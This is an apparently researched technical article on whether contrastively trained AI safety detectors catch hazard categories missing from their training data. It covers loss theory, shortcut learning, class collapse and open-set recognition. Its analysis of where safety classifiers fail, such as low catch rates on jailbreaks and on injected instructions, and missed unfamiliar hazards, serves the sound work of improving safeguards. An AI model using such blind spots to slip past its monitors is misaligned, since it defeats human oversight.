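# Do Contrastively Learned Safety Representations Generalize to Hazards Never Seen in Training?

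## What counts as an unseen hazard, and how safety detectors are trained

A safety detector is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Companies run these detectors alongside chatbots, where a high score can block a request or send it to a slower, more careful check. Most detectors learn from thousands of requests and replies that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. No set of examples covers every kind of harm, so much of a detector's usefulness depends on how well it scores the kinds missing from its examples.

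A chatbot's safety detector might be trained on unsafe examples that all ask for help with fraud, hateful writing or weapons. A teenager then asks the chatbot how to live on one small meal a day without her parents noticing. Her message involves no crime and no victim but herself, and it uses none of the vocabulary of fraud or weapons. The detector may still give it a high score if training produced a general measure of harm. If the detector learned only words and phrasings that happened to accompany harm in its training examples, it will probably give the message a low score and let it through.

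New kinds of harm turn up after a detector is trained. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests, which had long covered suicide and self-harm. A search for requests to break the law would miss one of OpenAI's sample messages, which comes from a user who likes talking to AIs more than to real people.

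A hazard here is a kind of harm that a detector should catch. An unseen hazard is one with no examples in the detector's safety training data.

### Embeddings, activations and three ways to build a detector

A model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that serve as coordinates. Texts with nearby coordinates count as similar. Sentence encoders, the models built to produce these embeddings, tend to group texts by topic. This is little help to a safety detector, because a question about how treaties came to ban nerve gas may land close to a request for a way to make it.

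Contrastive learning trains an encoder on pairs of examples. It moves their embeddings closer together if both are safe or both are unsafe, and farther apart if one is safe and the other is unsafe. Some versions instead use triplets, and require an example (the anchor) to lie closer to one of its own class than to one of the other class by a set margin. Hard negatives, which are examples that resemble the opposite class, like the treaty question above, are often the most useful because they help the encoder separate the two classes more precisely. A safety representation is an embedding space that separates safe from unsafe inputs.

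Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, built a detector this way. They fine-tuned a general-purpose sentence encoder on pairs labelled only harmful or benign. Then they grouped the harmful and benign embeddings separately, into between four and twelve clusters each, and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. The detector scores a new request by its distances to the nearest harmful prototype and the nearest benign one. It generally assigns the request to the closer side, with the exact cut-off set using a separate validation set. The rule doesn't check whether the request is close to either side, so the teenager's question could lie far from every prototype and still be classified as benign by a small margin.

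A probe is a small classifier trained to sort the activations of an existing language model. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text, with one long vector for each word or word fragment at each layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, took activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results for each word and averages over the text. If the average passes a threshold, it can trigger a safeguard. The probe leaves Gemini unchanged and adds very little computation, because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway. However, a probe can use only the distinctions already present in the language model's activations.

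Training can also reshape the language model's own activations. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, fine-tuned two open models with a triplet method on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign examples. The method pushes activations for harmful material away from their positions in the original model and towards the average of the new harmful activations, while keeping benign activations near their old positions. For hard negatives, they inserted an attack module between two layers to generate harmful activations that look benign. The resulting model is meant to break down or refuse when it receives a harmful request, so it needs no separate detector. On Llama 3 8B, attacks that tamper directly with the model's input embeddings succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 29% under earlier defences that also change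 activations. This method is a defence rather than a detector, but both can handle a new hazard only if its activations fall near those of the harmful training examples.

The Gemini probe involves no contrastive training, but probes are still relevant because they indicate what a language model's activations contain before contrastive training changes them.

### Four kinds of novelty

A claim that a detector "generalises to unseen data" can mean four rather different things.

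The test data may come from a new source. For example, developers might train a detector on fraud requests from one collection and test it on fraud requests that another team wrote. The hazard stays the same, but typical length, phrasing and labelling rules change. Qiu and Li ran twelve transfers of this type among four datasets. Each dataset mixes many kinds of harm, and the set-up does not ensure that the test dataset contains a hazard missing from the training dataset. Some of the transfers also change the format.

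A new format or attack style changes how a hazard is presented but not the hazard itself. The same fraud request might appear inside a role-play, in pieces over ten turns, or in the log of an AI agent using software tools. *UniGuard* (2026) tests this by writing the same safety case in different formats (a prompt, a response, a conversation or an agent's log) and measuring whether the embedding of one version retrieves the others. Format can greatly affect a detector's results. Qiu and Li also trained an ordinary classifier on their embeddings, and on complete prompts from a set of multi-turn attacks it wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. When they replayed the conversations turn by turn with the same threshold, and counted a conversation as blocked if any turn was flagged, the classifier blocked every harmless conversation.

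The usual way to imitate a new hazard is a leave-one-category-out test, which removes every example of one category from training and then tests the detector on that category. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did this with a small, non-contrastive detector and the WildGuardMix dataset, removing four topics chosen at random. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct. Without the four topics in training, F1 stayed at 98.9 for misinformation, fell from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud, and rose from 98.7 to 100 for violence. For copyright violations, it fell from 87.3 to 62.2. These scores are based on few test prompts. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the dataset, lists 31 copyright prompts in the test set. If the scores cover only those, the drop corresponds to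 catching 14 of them instead of 24.

Finally, the harmless material may be new and may look harmful. The standard example is a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. The test set XSTest consists largely of such prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adds such prompts to its training data. It pairs every harmful subcategory with a generated benign counterpart that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary and differs only in intent or framing.

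Success with one of these is weak evidence about the others, because a detector can pass each test using a different shortcut. A detector that relies on the vocabulary of fraud will do well on a new collection of fraud requests but be useless for eating disorders. One that flags anything unfamiliar will catch new hazards but also block the programmer. Published results are similarly uneven. Islam and Surdeanu trained a mid-sized version of their detector on a dataset called AEGIS2.0, and it reached an F1 of about 76 on WildGuardMix, which it was not trained on. The same version wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that Meta's Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It caught 27.4% of malicious instructions hidden in documents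 that an AI agent reads.

"Unseen" here means absent from the detector's safety training. The underlying encoder or language model has already been pretrained on enormous amounts of general text, which will include medical pages, memoirs and forum posts about eating disorders, so it has already learned a lot about the teenager's topic. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) gives some evidence that this earlier exposure matters. Its experiments varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining, and models trained on more of it classified toxic content better and had representations of toxicity that were less entangled with other features.

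A detector might therefore catch an unseen hazard because of pretraining alone, without any help from the contrastive step. Comparing the detector with the same base model without that step would test this. *UniGuard* makes this comparison for formats. The base model's closest match was another version of the same case 3% of the time. Ordinary safety training raised that to 18%, and adding the contrastive objective raised it to 43%. An equivalent test for hazards would compare the same three setups, with one hazard category left out of training in each.

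### Two hypotheses about what a detector learns

One hypothesis is that the detector's score tracks the hazard, meaning whatever makes a request dangerous. The other is that it tracks surface correlates, meaning features such as phrasing, format or vocabulary that accompany harm in the training data but don't make a request harmful.

Fomin explains that researchers usually assemble training data from many existing datasets, some of which are wholly malicious or wholly benign. In his collection of 17, six contain only attacks and five contain none. In those 11, any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. A detector can therefore score 99% by treating text formatted like one jailbreak collection as malicious and text formatted like the Enron emails, a public archive of office correspondence, as safe.

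If the detector responds to the hazard itself, a dangerous request should keep its high score when someone rewrites it in another style, and the score should fall when the intent becomes harmless but the alarming words stay. Leaving one dataset or category out of training should reduce accuracy only slightly. If the detector responds to surface features that correlate with the hazard, accuracy should be excellent on new examples from the training datasets but drop on other datasets. The detector should also flag the programmer and let the teenager through, unless her phrasing happens to resemble something in the fraud examples.

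Real detectors probably fall in between, as Fomin's measurements suggest. He broke down the activations of two language models into simpler features and looked at the 50 to which a probe gave the most weight. He then retrained the probe repeatedly, each time leaving out one dataset. Between 28% and 44% of those features, depending on the model, lost at least half their weight when some dataset was missing, which marks them as shortcuts. (The cut-off at half is a choice, and other cut-offs give anything from 14% to 56% for one of the models.) The rest kept more than half their weight whichever dataset was left out. He also deleted from the activations the directions that best identified the source dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, but it fell by 34 points on one set of attacks against AI agents and rose by 21 on a set of attacks by email. The directions that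 identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that signal danger, so deleting the first also affects the second.

In another in-between case, a detector may learn a real component of harm rather than a shortcut, but one that not every hazard has. Fraud, hate and weapons all involve someone who means to hurt someone else. A detector sensitive to that malice would correctly generalize to blackmail or poisoning, but it would still miss the teenager. The copyright result may be an example, since copying a book is very different from violence or fraud, though one topic out of four is weak evidence for any explanation.

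### Measuring detection

A detector scores each example and flags those above a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of safe examples it flags. AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An invented set of ten requests shows how these measures relate.

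| Score | Request | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Making a bomb | unsafe |
| 0.90 | Running a card scam | unsafe |
| 0.85 | Killing a Python process | safe |
| 0.80 | Writing a racist leaflet | unsafe |
| 0.60 | Hiding skipped meals | unsafe |
| 0.50 | History of gun laws | safe |
| 0.40 | Disputing a bank charge | safe |
| 0.30 | Fasting to a dangerous weight | unsafe |
| 0.20 | Baking bread | safe |
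| 0.10 | Learning Spanish | safe |

Five unsafe and five safe requests make 25 unsafe-safe pairs. The two highest-scoring unsafe requests each outscore all five safe ones, the leaflet and skipped-meals requests each outscore four, and the fasting request outscores two. The unsafe request therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.80. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector catches four of the five unsafe requests and flags one of the five safe ones, for a detection rate of 80% at a false-positive rate of 20%. If the operator accepts no false alarms, the threshold must be above 0.85, and the detector catches only two of the five unsafe requests.

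Now suppose that the two eating-disorder requests are the unseen hazard. Compared with the same safe requests, the three familiar harmful requests have an AUC of 0.93 (14 of 15 pairs), while the two new ones have an AUC of 0.60 (6 of 10), barely better than guessing. At zero false alarms, the detector catches neither of the new ones. The pooled AUC of 0.80 doesn't show these differences, so separate results for each hazard at a fixed false-positive rate are more informative.

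The fixed false-positive rate also has to be low, because most traffic is harmless. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if a detector with a 1% false-positive rate caught all 100, it would also flag about 10,000 other messages.

### How the list of categories decides what is unseen

The result of a leave-one-category-out test depends on how the categories are drawn. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the organisation MLCommons, has one of the most widely used lists, with twelve hazards. Some are narrow, such as defamation, while Nonviolent Crimes is very broad and covers fraud, hacking, drug offences, theft, arson, labour trafficking and the illegal manufacture of guns. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons share a category with high-yield explosives, and disordered eating comes under Suicide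 and Self-Harm.

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) merged the twelve hazards into seven classes, partly because some hazards had too few public examples to support a class. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it has little to do with how similar the harms are. The table shows whether four further requests would count as unseen for a detector trained on examples of fraud, hate and nerve gas.

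| New request | Twelve hazards | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking an account | seen, grouped with fraud | seen, grouped with fraud |
| Planning an assault | unseen | seen, grouped with nerve gas |
| Defaming a neighbour | unseen | seen, grouped with hate |
| Hiding skipped meals | unseen | unseen |

The detector and the requests are the same in both columns, but two of the four verdicts change with the list. If the training data had included suicide, the last row would change too, and the teenager's question would count as seen even though no training example resembled it.

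Finer lists create the opposite problem, because a category removed from the training data may closely resemble one that remains. WildGuardMix, the dataset in Islam and Surdeanu's test, divides misinformation into two subcategories, one for false or misleading information and one for material harm caused by misinformation. They removed the false or misleading information subcategory. Going by the counts in *WildGuard*, the material harm subcategory has nearly 1,500 training prompts, so the unchanged score of 98.9 is not very surprising. The score fell for copyright, which the taxonomy places beside two much less similar subcategories about private and confidential information. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that their detector learned higher-level signals of unsafe behaviour rather than memorising topics. Their results fit a detector that needs a closely related category in training about as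 well.

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) use "unseen" in yet another way. They train a model that takes a list of risk categories as part of its input. They delete categories from the list and reward the model for detecting that a harmful example fits none of those left, and for proposing a name for the category it belongs to. The examples stay in the training data, so the hazard is missing only from the list.

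The lists also change. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the forerunner of *AILuminate*, had thirteen categories, tested seven of them and did not claim to cover every hazard. Some hazards appear on no list. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) searched 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks for one that covers a child who mentions to a chatbot that somebody is hurting her. They found no category for the child's own disclosure, although child abuse often appears as content a model must not produce or a user must not seek. A leave-one-category-out test built on any of those lists therefore could not include such a disclosure.

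## What the contrastive training objective does and does not guarantee

Contrastive safety training often labels examples only as harmful or benign, without distinguishing between hazard categories. The developer chooses a loss, a formula that computes one number from the embeddings and their labels, and training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that number. Theorists have worked out exactly which embeddings minimize the standard contrastive loss. Their results determine where the training examples are placed, but not where a hazard missing from the training data is placed.

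### The loss, term by term

The standard version comes from Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, who developed it for image recognition. Training runs on one batch of examples at a time. Each example takes a turn as the anchor. The other examples with its label are its positives, and those with a different label are its negatives. The loss for anchor i is

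loss(i) = − average over positives p of log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / t) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / t) ]

and the total adds this up over all anchors. Here zᵢ is the anchor's embedding, scaled to length 1. The product zᵢ·zₚ measures similarity, from 1 for embeddings that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. The sum in the denominator runs over every other example a in the batch, positives and negatives alike. The fraction is therefore the positive's share of the anchor's total similarity to the batch, and the loss falls as the positives' shares grow.

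The temperature t sets how much the closest examples dominate. Each negative pushes the anchor away with a force proportional to exp(similarity / t). At t = 0.5, a negative with similarity 0.9 pushes about 37 times as hard as one with similarity −0.9. At t = 0.1, a common setting, it pushes about 66 million times as hard. Khosla and colleagues point out that the loss therefore concentrates on hard examples without a separate search for them.

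The triplet loss, which *FaceNet* (2015) used for face recognition, compares one positive and one negative at a time:

triplet loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m)

where d is a distance and m is the margin. With a margin of 0.5, a positive at distance 0.3 and a negative at 0.6 give a loss of 0.2. Once the negative is at 0.8 or beyond, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. *FaceNet* preferred this to an earlier loss that pulls all images of one face to a single point. Simko and colleagues, whose defence also uses triplets, do want the harmful examples together, so that harmful requests lead to uniform replies.

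### Where the training examples end up

For two classes of equal size, the smallest possible value of the supervised contrastive loss takes only a few lines to derive. Take a batch of n harmful and n benign examples, and let P be the anchor's average similarity to its n − 1 positives and N its average similarity to its n negatives. Splitting the logarithm of the fraction gives

loss(i) = −P/t + log [ Σ over positives of exp(similarity/t) + Σ over negatives of exp(similarity/t) ]

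The exponential curve bends upwards, so a sum of exponentials is never smaller than the same number of copies of the exponential of the average. The bracket is therefore at least (n − 1)·exp(P/t) + n·exp(N/t), and moving the −P/t inside the logarithm gives

loss(i) ≥ log [ (n − 1) + n·exp((N − P)/t) ]

Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so N − P cannot go below −2. The minimum loss for an anchor is log((n − 1) + n·exp(−2/t)), reached only if all its positives share its embedding and all its negatives are at the opposite point. With n = 4 and t = 0.5, the minimum is log(3 + 4 × 0.0183), or about 1.123. It isn't zero because the anchor's normalized similarity is divided among three positives.

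Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved more generally, in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, that with any number of equally large classes, the loss is lowest when each class shrinks to one point and the points are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes. They also trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and its loss fell to 824.73, close to the theoretical minimum of 824.49.

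The proof assumes an encoder flexible enough to place every training example anywhere. This is a reasonable approximation for a large network, but such an encoder can reach the minimum loss by sorting the examples on any feature that separates them.

### A toy detector with two features

Suppose an encoder measures only two features of a request. Harm, c, is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. Phrasing, s, is +1 for alarming wording and −1 for ordinary wording. The embedding is a single number, a·c + b·s, with a + b = 1. In the training data, every harmful request has alarming wording and every harmless one has ordinary wording, so c = s and every embedding is +1 or −1, whatever the value of b.

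All these encoders reach the same minimum training loss, 1.123 in the example above. Training longer or validating on data from the same source cannot distinguish them. They differ only on requests that are harmful but phrased like harmless ones, or vice versa.

| Request | c | s | Position if b = 0.2 | Position if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a card scam | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baking bread | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
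| Hiding skipped meals | +1 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Killing a Python process | −1 | +1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The new hazard falls at a − b, or 1 − 2b. With b = 0.2 this is 0.6, on the harmful side of zero. With b = 0.8 it is −0.6, on the harmless side, so the detector misses it. The programmer's request moves the other way, so an encoder that misses the teenager also raises a false alarm about the programmer. (Rescaling to length 1 would turn 0.6 into 1 and −0.6 into −1, without changing either sign.) A low training loss therefore doesn't determine where an unseen hazard falls.

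Changing the loss does not help. In the toy example, the triplet loss is zero for every b as long as the margin is no more than 2, and an ordinary classifier's loss also depends only on a + b. The example is a favorable case, because harm is a single feature and the new hazard has it. If the danger in an eating disorder has nothing measurable in common with the danger in fraud, even b = 0 won't help.

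*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun et al., 2021) proved a similar result for contrastive learning without labels, where the positive is an altered copy of the anchor. If there are unlimited negatives and the features' values are evenly spread, an encoder can reach the minimum loss whether it keeps or discards any given feature. Discarding a useful feature in this way is called feature suppression.

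Their experiments suggest that an encoder with a lower loss can even be worse at some features. They trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. The encoders with lower loss tended to be better at colour, the easy feature, but worse at shape and texture.

A small embedding adds to the problem. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analysed a linear encoder trained without labels and with too few dimensions to hold all the features in its data. The solution with the smallest weights keeps the features that vary most across examples, and drops the feature that defines the class if it varies less. They then added random bits to images of handwritten digits. Training without labels gave 61% accuracy on the digits, and adding a supervised term raised that to 79%. Labels help here because the random bits don't predict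 the digit, but they would not help against alarming phrasing that always accompanies harm.

### Class collapse

At the optimum, a request about card fraud and one about nerve gas, both labeled unsafe, have the same embedding. This is called class collapse. It removes differences that a yes-or-no detector doesn't need for the training hazards but that a new hazard may depend on. For example, the user might be the person at risk equally often in the safe and unsafe training examples. A collapsed encoder drops that feature, and a developer who later adds a few examples of eating disorders will have trouble separating them from anything else.

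In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) proved that, given enough data, an encoder that collapses its training examples is about as bad as possible at telling subclasses apart. But Xue and colleagues showed that in a linear model, where every encoder with minimum loss collapses the training examples, some of these encoders still separate the subclasses of new examples almost perfectly. The one with the smallest weights ignores the subclass feature completely. They conjecture that collapse happens in practice because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find simple solutions of this type.

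They also observed this in a neural network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using only 20 broad labels. At intervals during training, they tested whether a simple classifier could recover the 100 original classes from the embeddings. Accuracy on the original classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad labels never dropped. Adding an unsupervised contrastive term, which pushes every example away from every other, raised the final accuracy on the original classes from 26% to 41%.

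*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) derives exactly how much weight the unsupervised term needs to prevent collapse. For two classes, a temperature of 0.5 and many examples per class, the formula gives about 3.6% of the total. However, the solution only spreads each class out evenly, so any two members of a class are equally similar. In a class of harmful requests, a fraud request would be no closer to another fraud request than to one about nerve gas.

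Chen and colleagues found a related problem with their loss, which stays the same if members of a class swap places. Two embeddings that both spread out their classes differed by 35 points in how well they transferred to subclasses. A useful arrangement must therefore come from something other than the loss, such as the encoder's design or pretraining. To address this, they combined a spreading term with a second network that reconstructs each input, which forces the embedding to keep some detail. Across five datasets, this improved subclass accuracy by an average of 11 points over the plain loss.

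The practical damage from collapse varies a lot. When Lee and colleagues trained an image network on 100 classes and tested it on eleven other recognition tasks, the nearly collapsed version averaged 68.0%, against 69.1% for the best mixture and 63.1% for training without labels. Collapse may have done so little harm because they measured it on the output of a small final network, which they discarded before the tests, as Khosla and colleagues also do. Training with 100 labels may also force an encoder to keep many distinctions. Safety training with two labels forces it to keep far fewer, so the larger losses on CIFAR-100 are probably a better guide to the damage there.

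### Why simple features tend to win

So far, nothing favours a large b over a small one. But in practice, alarming vocabulary is much easier to detect than harm, and several results suggest that training favours features that are easier to detect.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a small neural network trained with an ordinary classification loss. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input alone reveals it. A third input is a shortcut that usually equals the label. The network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and relying on it then slows learning of the real rule. With an amount of data that would be enough to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% where it doesn't.

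This theorem covers only shortcuts that almost never fail in training. For a shortcut that fails at a constant rate, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network can eventually learn the real rule, though it also keeps the shortcut.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains the effect of more data by treating training as compression. Under this account, training favors the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting the bits that describe the rule and the extra bits for each example it predicts badly. Suppose that a phrasing rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.1 extra bits per example, while a harm rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and no extra bits. The harm rule needs fewer bits in total only when there are more than 9,000 examples. If phrasing predicts the label perfectly, the phrasing rule needs no extra bits either, and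 adding more data of the same kind will never favor the harm rule.

Too much data can also be a problem. When a model can tell which source an input comes from, a complicated rule that exploits each source's quirks may predict slightly better than the robust rule, and with enough examples that small advantage outweighs the rule's complexity. Fomin's 17 safety datasets, many of them wholly malicious or wholly benign, contain plenty of such quirks. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with misleading colours and watermarks, and the networks switched between features in the predicted order.

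### What ordinary classification shares

Most of these problems also arise in ordinary classification. An ordinary classifier fits the toy data equally well with any b, and the shortcut theorem is itself about ordinary classification. Graf and colleagues proved that the ordinary classification loss also reaches its minimum at full class collapse if the embeddings and the classifier's weights cannot grow without limit.

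The differences are in degree. In the experiments, contrastive training packed each class more tightly but was much slower to fit random labels, and on CIFAR-10 it could not fit them fully once more than 80% were random. This does not show that contrastive training resists learning surface correlates, because random labels have no pattern, while a surface correlate is a consistent pattern and therefore easy to learn.

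*OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2022) raises an objection specific to contrastive training, arguing that it draws an unknown class towards the most similar known class. This would help a safety detector if a new hazard resembles a known one, but hurt it if the hazard looks more like harmless conversation.

### What can favour the hazard feature

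In practice, developers rarely train contrastive detectors from scratch on data as bad as the toy example. Pretraining, varied hazards, hard negatives and short fine-tuning can each favour the hazard feature, but each depends on an assumption.

Pretraining sets the encoder's starting point. In the toy example, the loss depends only on a + b, so each gradient descent step changes a and b by the same amount, and a − b never changes. An encoder that starts at a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, and the new hazard stays at 0.4. If the starting values are swapped, it stays at −0.4. The assumption is that the pretrained encoder already responds more to harm than to phrasing, and that fine-tuning doesn't reverse this, which it could if phrasing is the larger signal. If phrasing varied twice as much as harm, its contribution to the embedding would grow four times as fast.

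Training on varied hazards helps generalization if their surface features vary too. Suppose the training data covers K hazards, each with its own telltale phrasing, and harm is the only feature they share. Give each phrasing the value +1 in harmful examples on its topic, −1 in safe examples on that topic and 0 elsewhere. Many sets of weights fit these data perfectly, but the set with the smallest sum of squares gives harm a weight of K/(K + 1). A new hazard with none of the familiar phrasings then scores 0.5 after training on one hazard, 0.75 after three and 0.9 after nine.

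This calculation assumes that the hazards don't all share a surface feature. If one team wrote every harmful example in the same blunt style, training would give that style the same weight as harm. A new hazard written in the opposite style would then score exactly zero, however many hazards the training data covered.

Hard negatives remove the tie. If we add the programmer's request to the toy training data as a safe example, it lands at 2b − 1, which equals the correct value of −1 only if b = 0. A hard positive, such as a politely worded fraud request, has the same effect. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, gives the most weight to pairs from the same class that differ only in the misleading cue.

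Robinson and colleagues proved a more general version for training without labels. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, that feature cannot distinguish them, and any encoder with minimum loss discards it. If every request in a batch contains the word "kill", the encoder has to tell them apart by something else. Harder negatives also had a drawback in their experiments, improving the representation of shape and texture but worsening that of colour. Discarding the word "kill" is fine, but a racial slur may be both a surface feature and good evidence of harm, so discarding it could lose that evidence.

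A few hard examples may not be enough to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear classifier with one real feature and one misleading one. The misleading feature dominates if its strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of the real one, where α is the share of training examples in which the two agree. If phrasing and harm agree in 95% of examples, phrasing dominates once it is about 1.1 times as strong as harm. If they agree in 75%, it has to be twice as strong.

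Using hard negatives assumes that the developer knows which surface features could mislead the encoder. Searching for negatives close to the anchor, as in *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2022), partly avoids this assumption because it finds whatever the current encoder confuses. But the search is limited to examples in the dataset and relies on their labels being right. Hard negatives can also make collapse worse. The extreme version of the method in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) clusters each class tightly and pushes the classes as far apart as possible.

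The CIFAR-100 experiment supports short fine-tuning, since the network there learned the finer classes before it lost them. Stopping early could preserve distinctions that a new hazard depends on. However, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the shortcut is learned first, in which case stopping early keeps the shortcut and prevents the network from learning the real rule. The two results are compatible if the encoder already represents harm before fine-tuning, because a short run then only has to put an existing feature to use. If the encoder has to learn harm from the safety data, a short run will probably leave it relying on vocabulary.

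## Evidence from recognising classes absent from training

The theory doesn't settle where an encoder places a hazard that was missing from its training data, so the question needs experiments. Image-recognition researchers have run many on a similar problem called open-set recognition, in which a network trained on some classes of photograph must sort new images into those classes and detect any that belong to none of them.

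### Scoring the unknown

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested networks on classes withheld from training. On CIFAR-10, they trained on six of the ten classes and kept the other four for the test. On the harder TinyImageNet, they trained on 20 classes and tested on those plus 180 unknown ones. Each image gets a score for how likely it is to belong to any known class, and AUC measures how well that score separates images of known classes from images of unknown ones.

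The usual score was the network's highest class probability. The network computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so an image with logits of 10, 2 and 1 gets the same probabilities as one with logits of 5, −3 and −4. Images from unknown classes tend to produce weaker activations, and the conversion removes much of that signal. Vaze and colleagues therefore used the largest logit, which is 10 for the first image and 5 for the second.

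The study found that networks that classified known classes more accurately also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones. Across three methods and the standard benchmarks, accuracy on known classes and AUC on unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. Some of that must come from differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from other digits. But the pattern also held when many network designs were compared on the same data from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The correlation there was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

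Better ordinary training matched the specialised methods of the time. On TinyImageNet, longer training and more varied image augmentation raised the standard method's AUC from 0.58 to 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the best specialised method. Using the largest logit added very little on this dataset.

The similarity of the unknown classes to the known ones mattered more than the number of unknown classes. For bird species, AUC was 0.88 when the unknown species shared few visible attributes with the known ones and 0.79 when they shared many. On ImageNet, similar unknown classes lowered performance by 5 to 6 points, while going from 1,000 random unknown classes to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.6 points. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) calls the underlying problem the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently assigns a new class to the known class it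 resembles.

Vaze and colleagues also doubted that the older benchmarks measured recognition of new classes. In one of them, a network learns four kinds of vehicle and then has to reject bees, porcupines and babies. It could do this from differences in colour or texture, without learning anything useful about what makes an object a new kind. Similarly, a safety detector tested on harmful tweets and harmless office emails could succeed by telling tweets from emails.

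### Results with large pretrained models

Most of the networks in the 2021 tests learned only from the benchmark's own images. Later work often starts from models like CLIP, which learned by contrastive training on images paired with text. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared pretrained models without retraining them. CLIP's AUC was between 0.84 and 0.88, depending on the score, while that of ResNet-50, an older network, was between 0.48 and 0.65. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that CLIP and DINOv2, another large pretrained model, did much better than networks pretrained on ImageNet.

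This broadly supports the 2021 finding that better general features help, but accuracy on known classes no longer reliably predicts how well a model detects unknown ones. *COOkeD* (2025) combines an image classifier with CLIP. Pairing its smallest classifier with a larger version of CLIP raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%, and raised the detection score for unknown classes similar to the known ones from 64.9 to 73.6. Keeping the smaller CLIP and upgrading the classifier instead raised accuracy almost as much, to 80.9%, but raised the detection score only to 65.4.

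The best model also depends on the test. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared CLIP with SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type, and their ranking reversed between a test on handwritten digits and one on ImageNet classes. A developer who picks an encoder because it detects one kind of novelty well therefore has little assurance that it will detect another kind well.

Pretraining also makes it unclear which classes count as unknown. The pretraining data for one of the large networks that Vaze and colleagues tested included the supposedly unknown classes. Azizmalayeri and Rohban compared a small network pretrained on ImageNet with versions of the same network pretrained on computer-generated fractals, which contain no natural objects. After training on six CIFAR-10 classes, the ImageNet version had an AUC of 0.90 for detecting the other four as unknown, compared with 0.82 for the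 fractal versions. On digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, the choice of pretraining data made almost no difference. By analogy, a safety detector might do worse on a hazard that its encoder's pretraining text hardly covered.

### The pull towards a known class

CLIP's contrastive training used a vast range of images and captions, but supervised contrastive training on a short list of classes may have a different effect. Suppose an encoder trained to group cats together and separate them from trucks and ships is given a picture of a dog. It has learned to place images with fur, ears and paws near the cats and far from the vehicles, and its training never required it to separate dogs from cats. It therefore places the dog beside the cats, and a detector that flags only images far from every known class will miss it.

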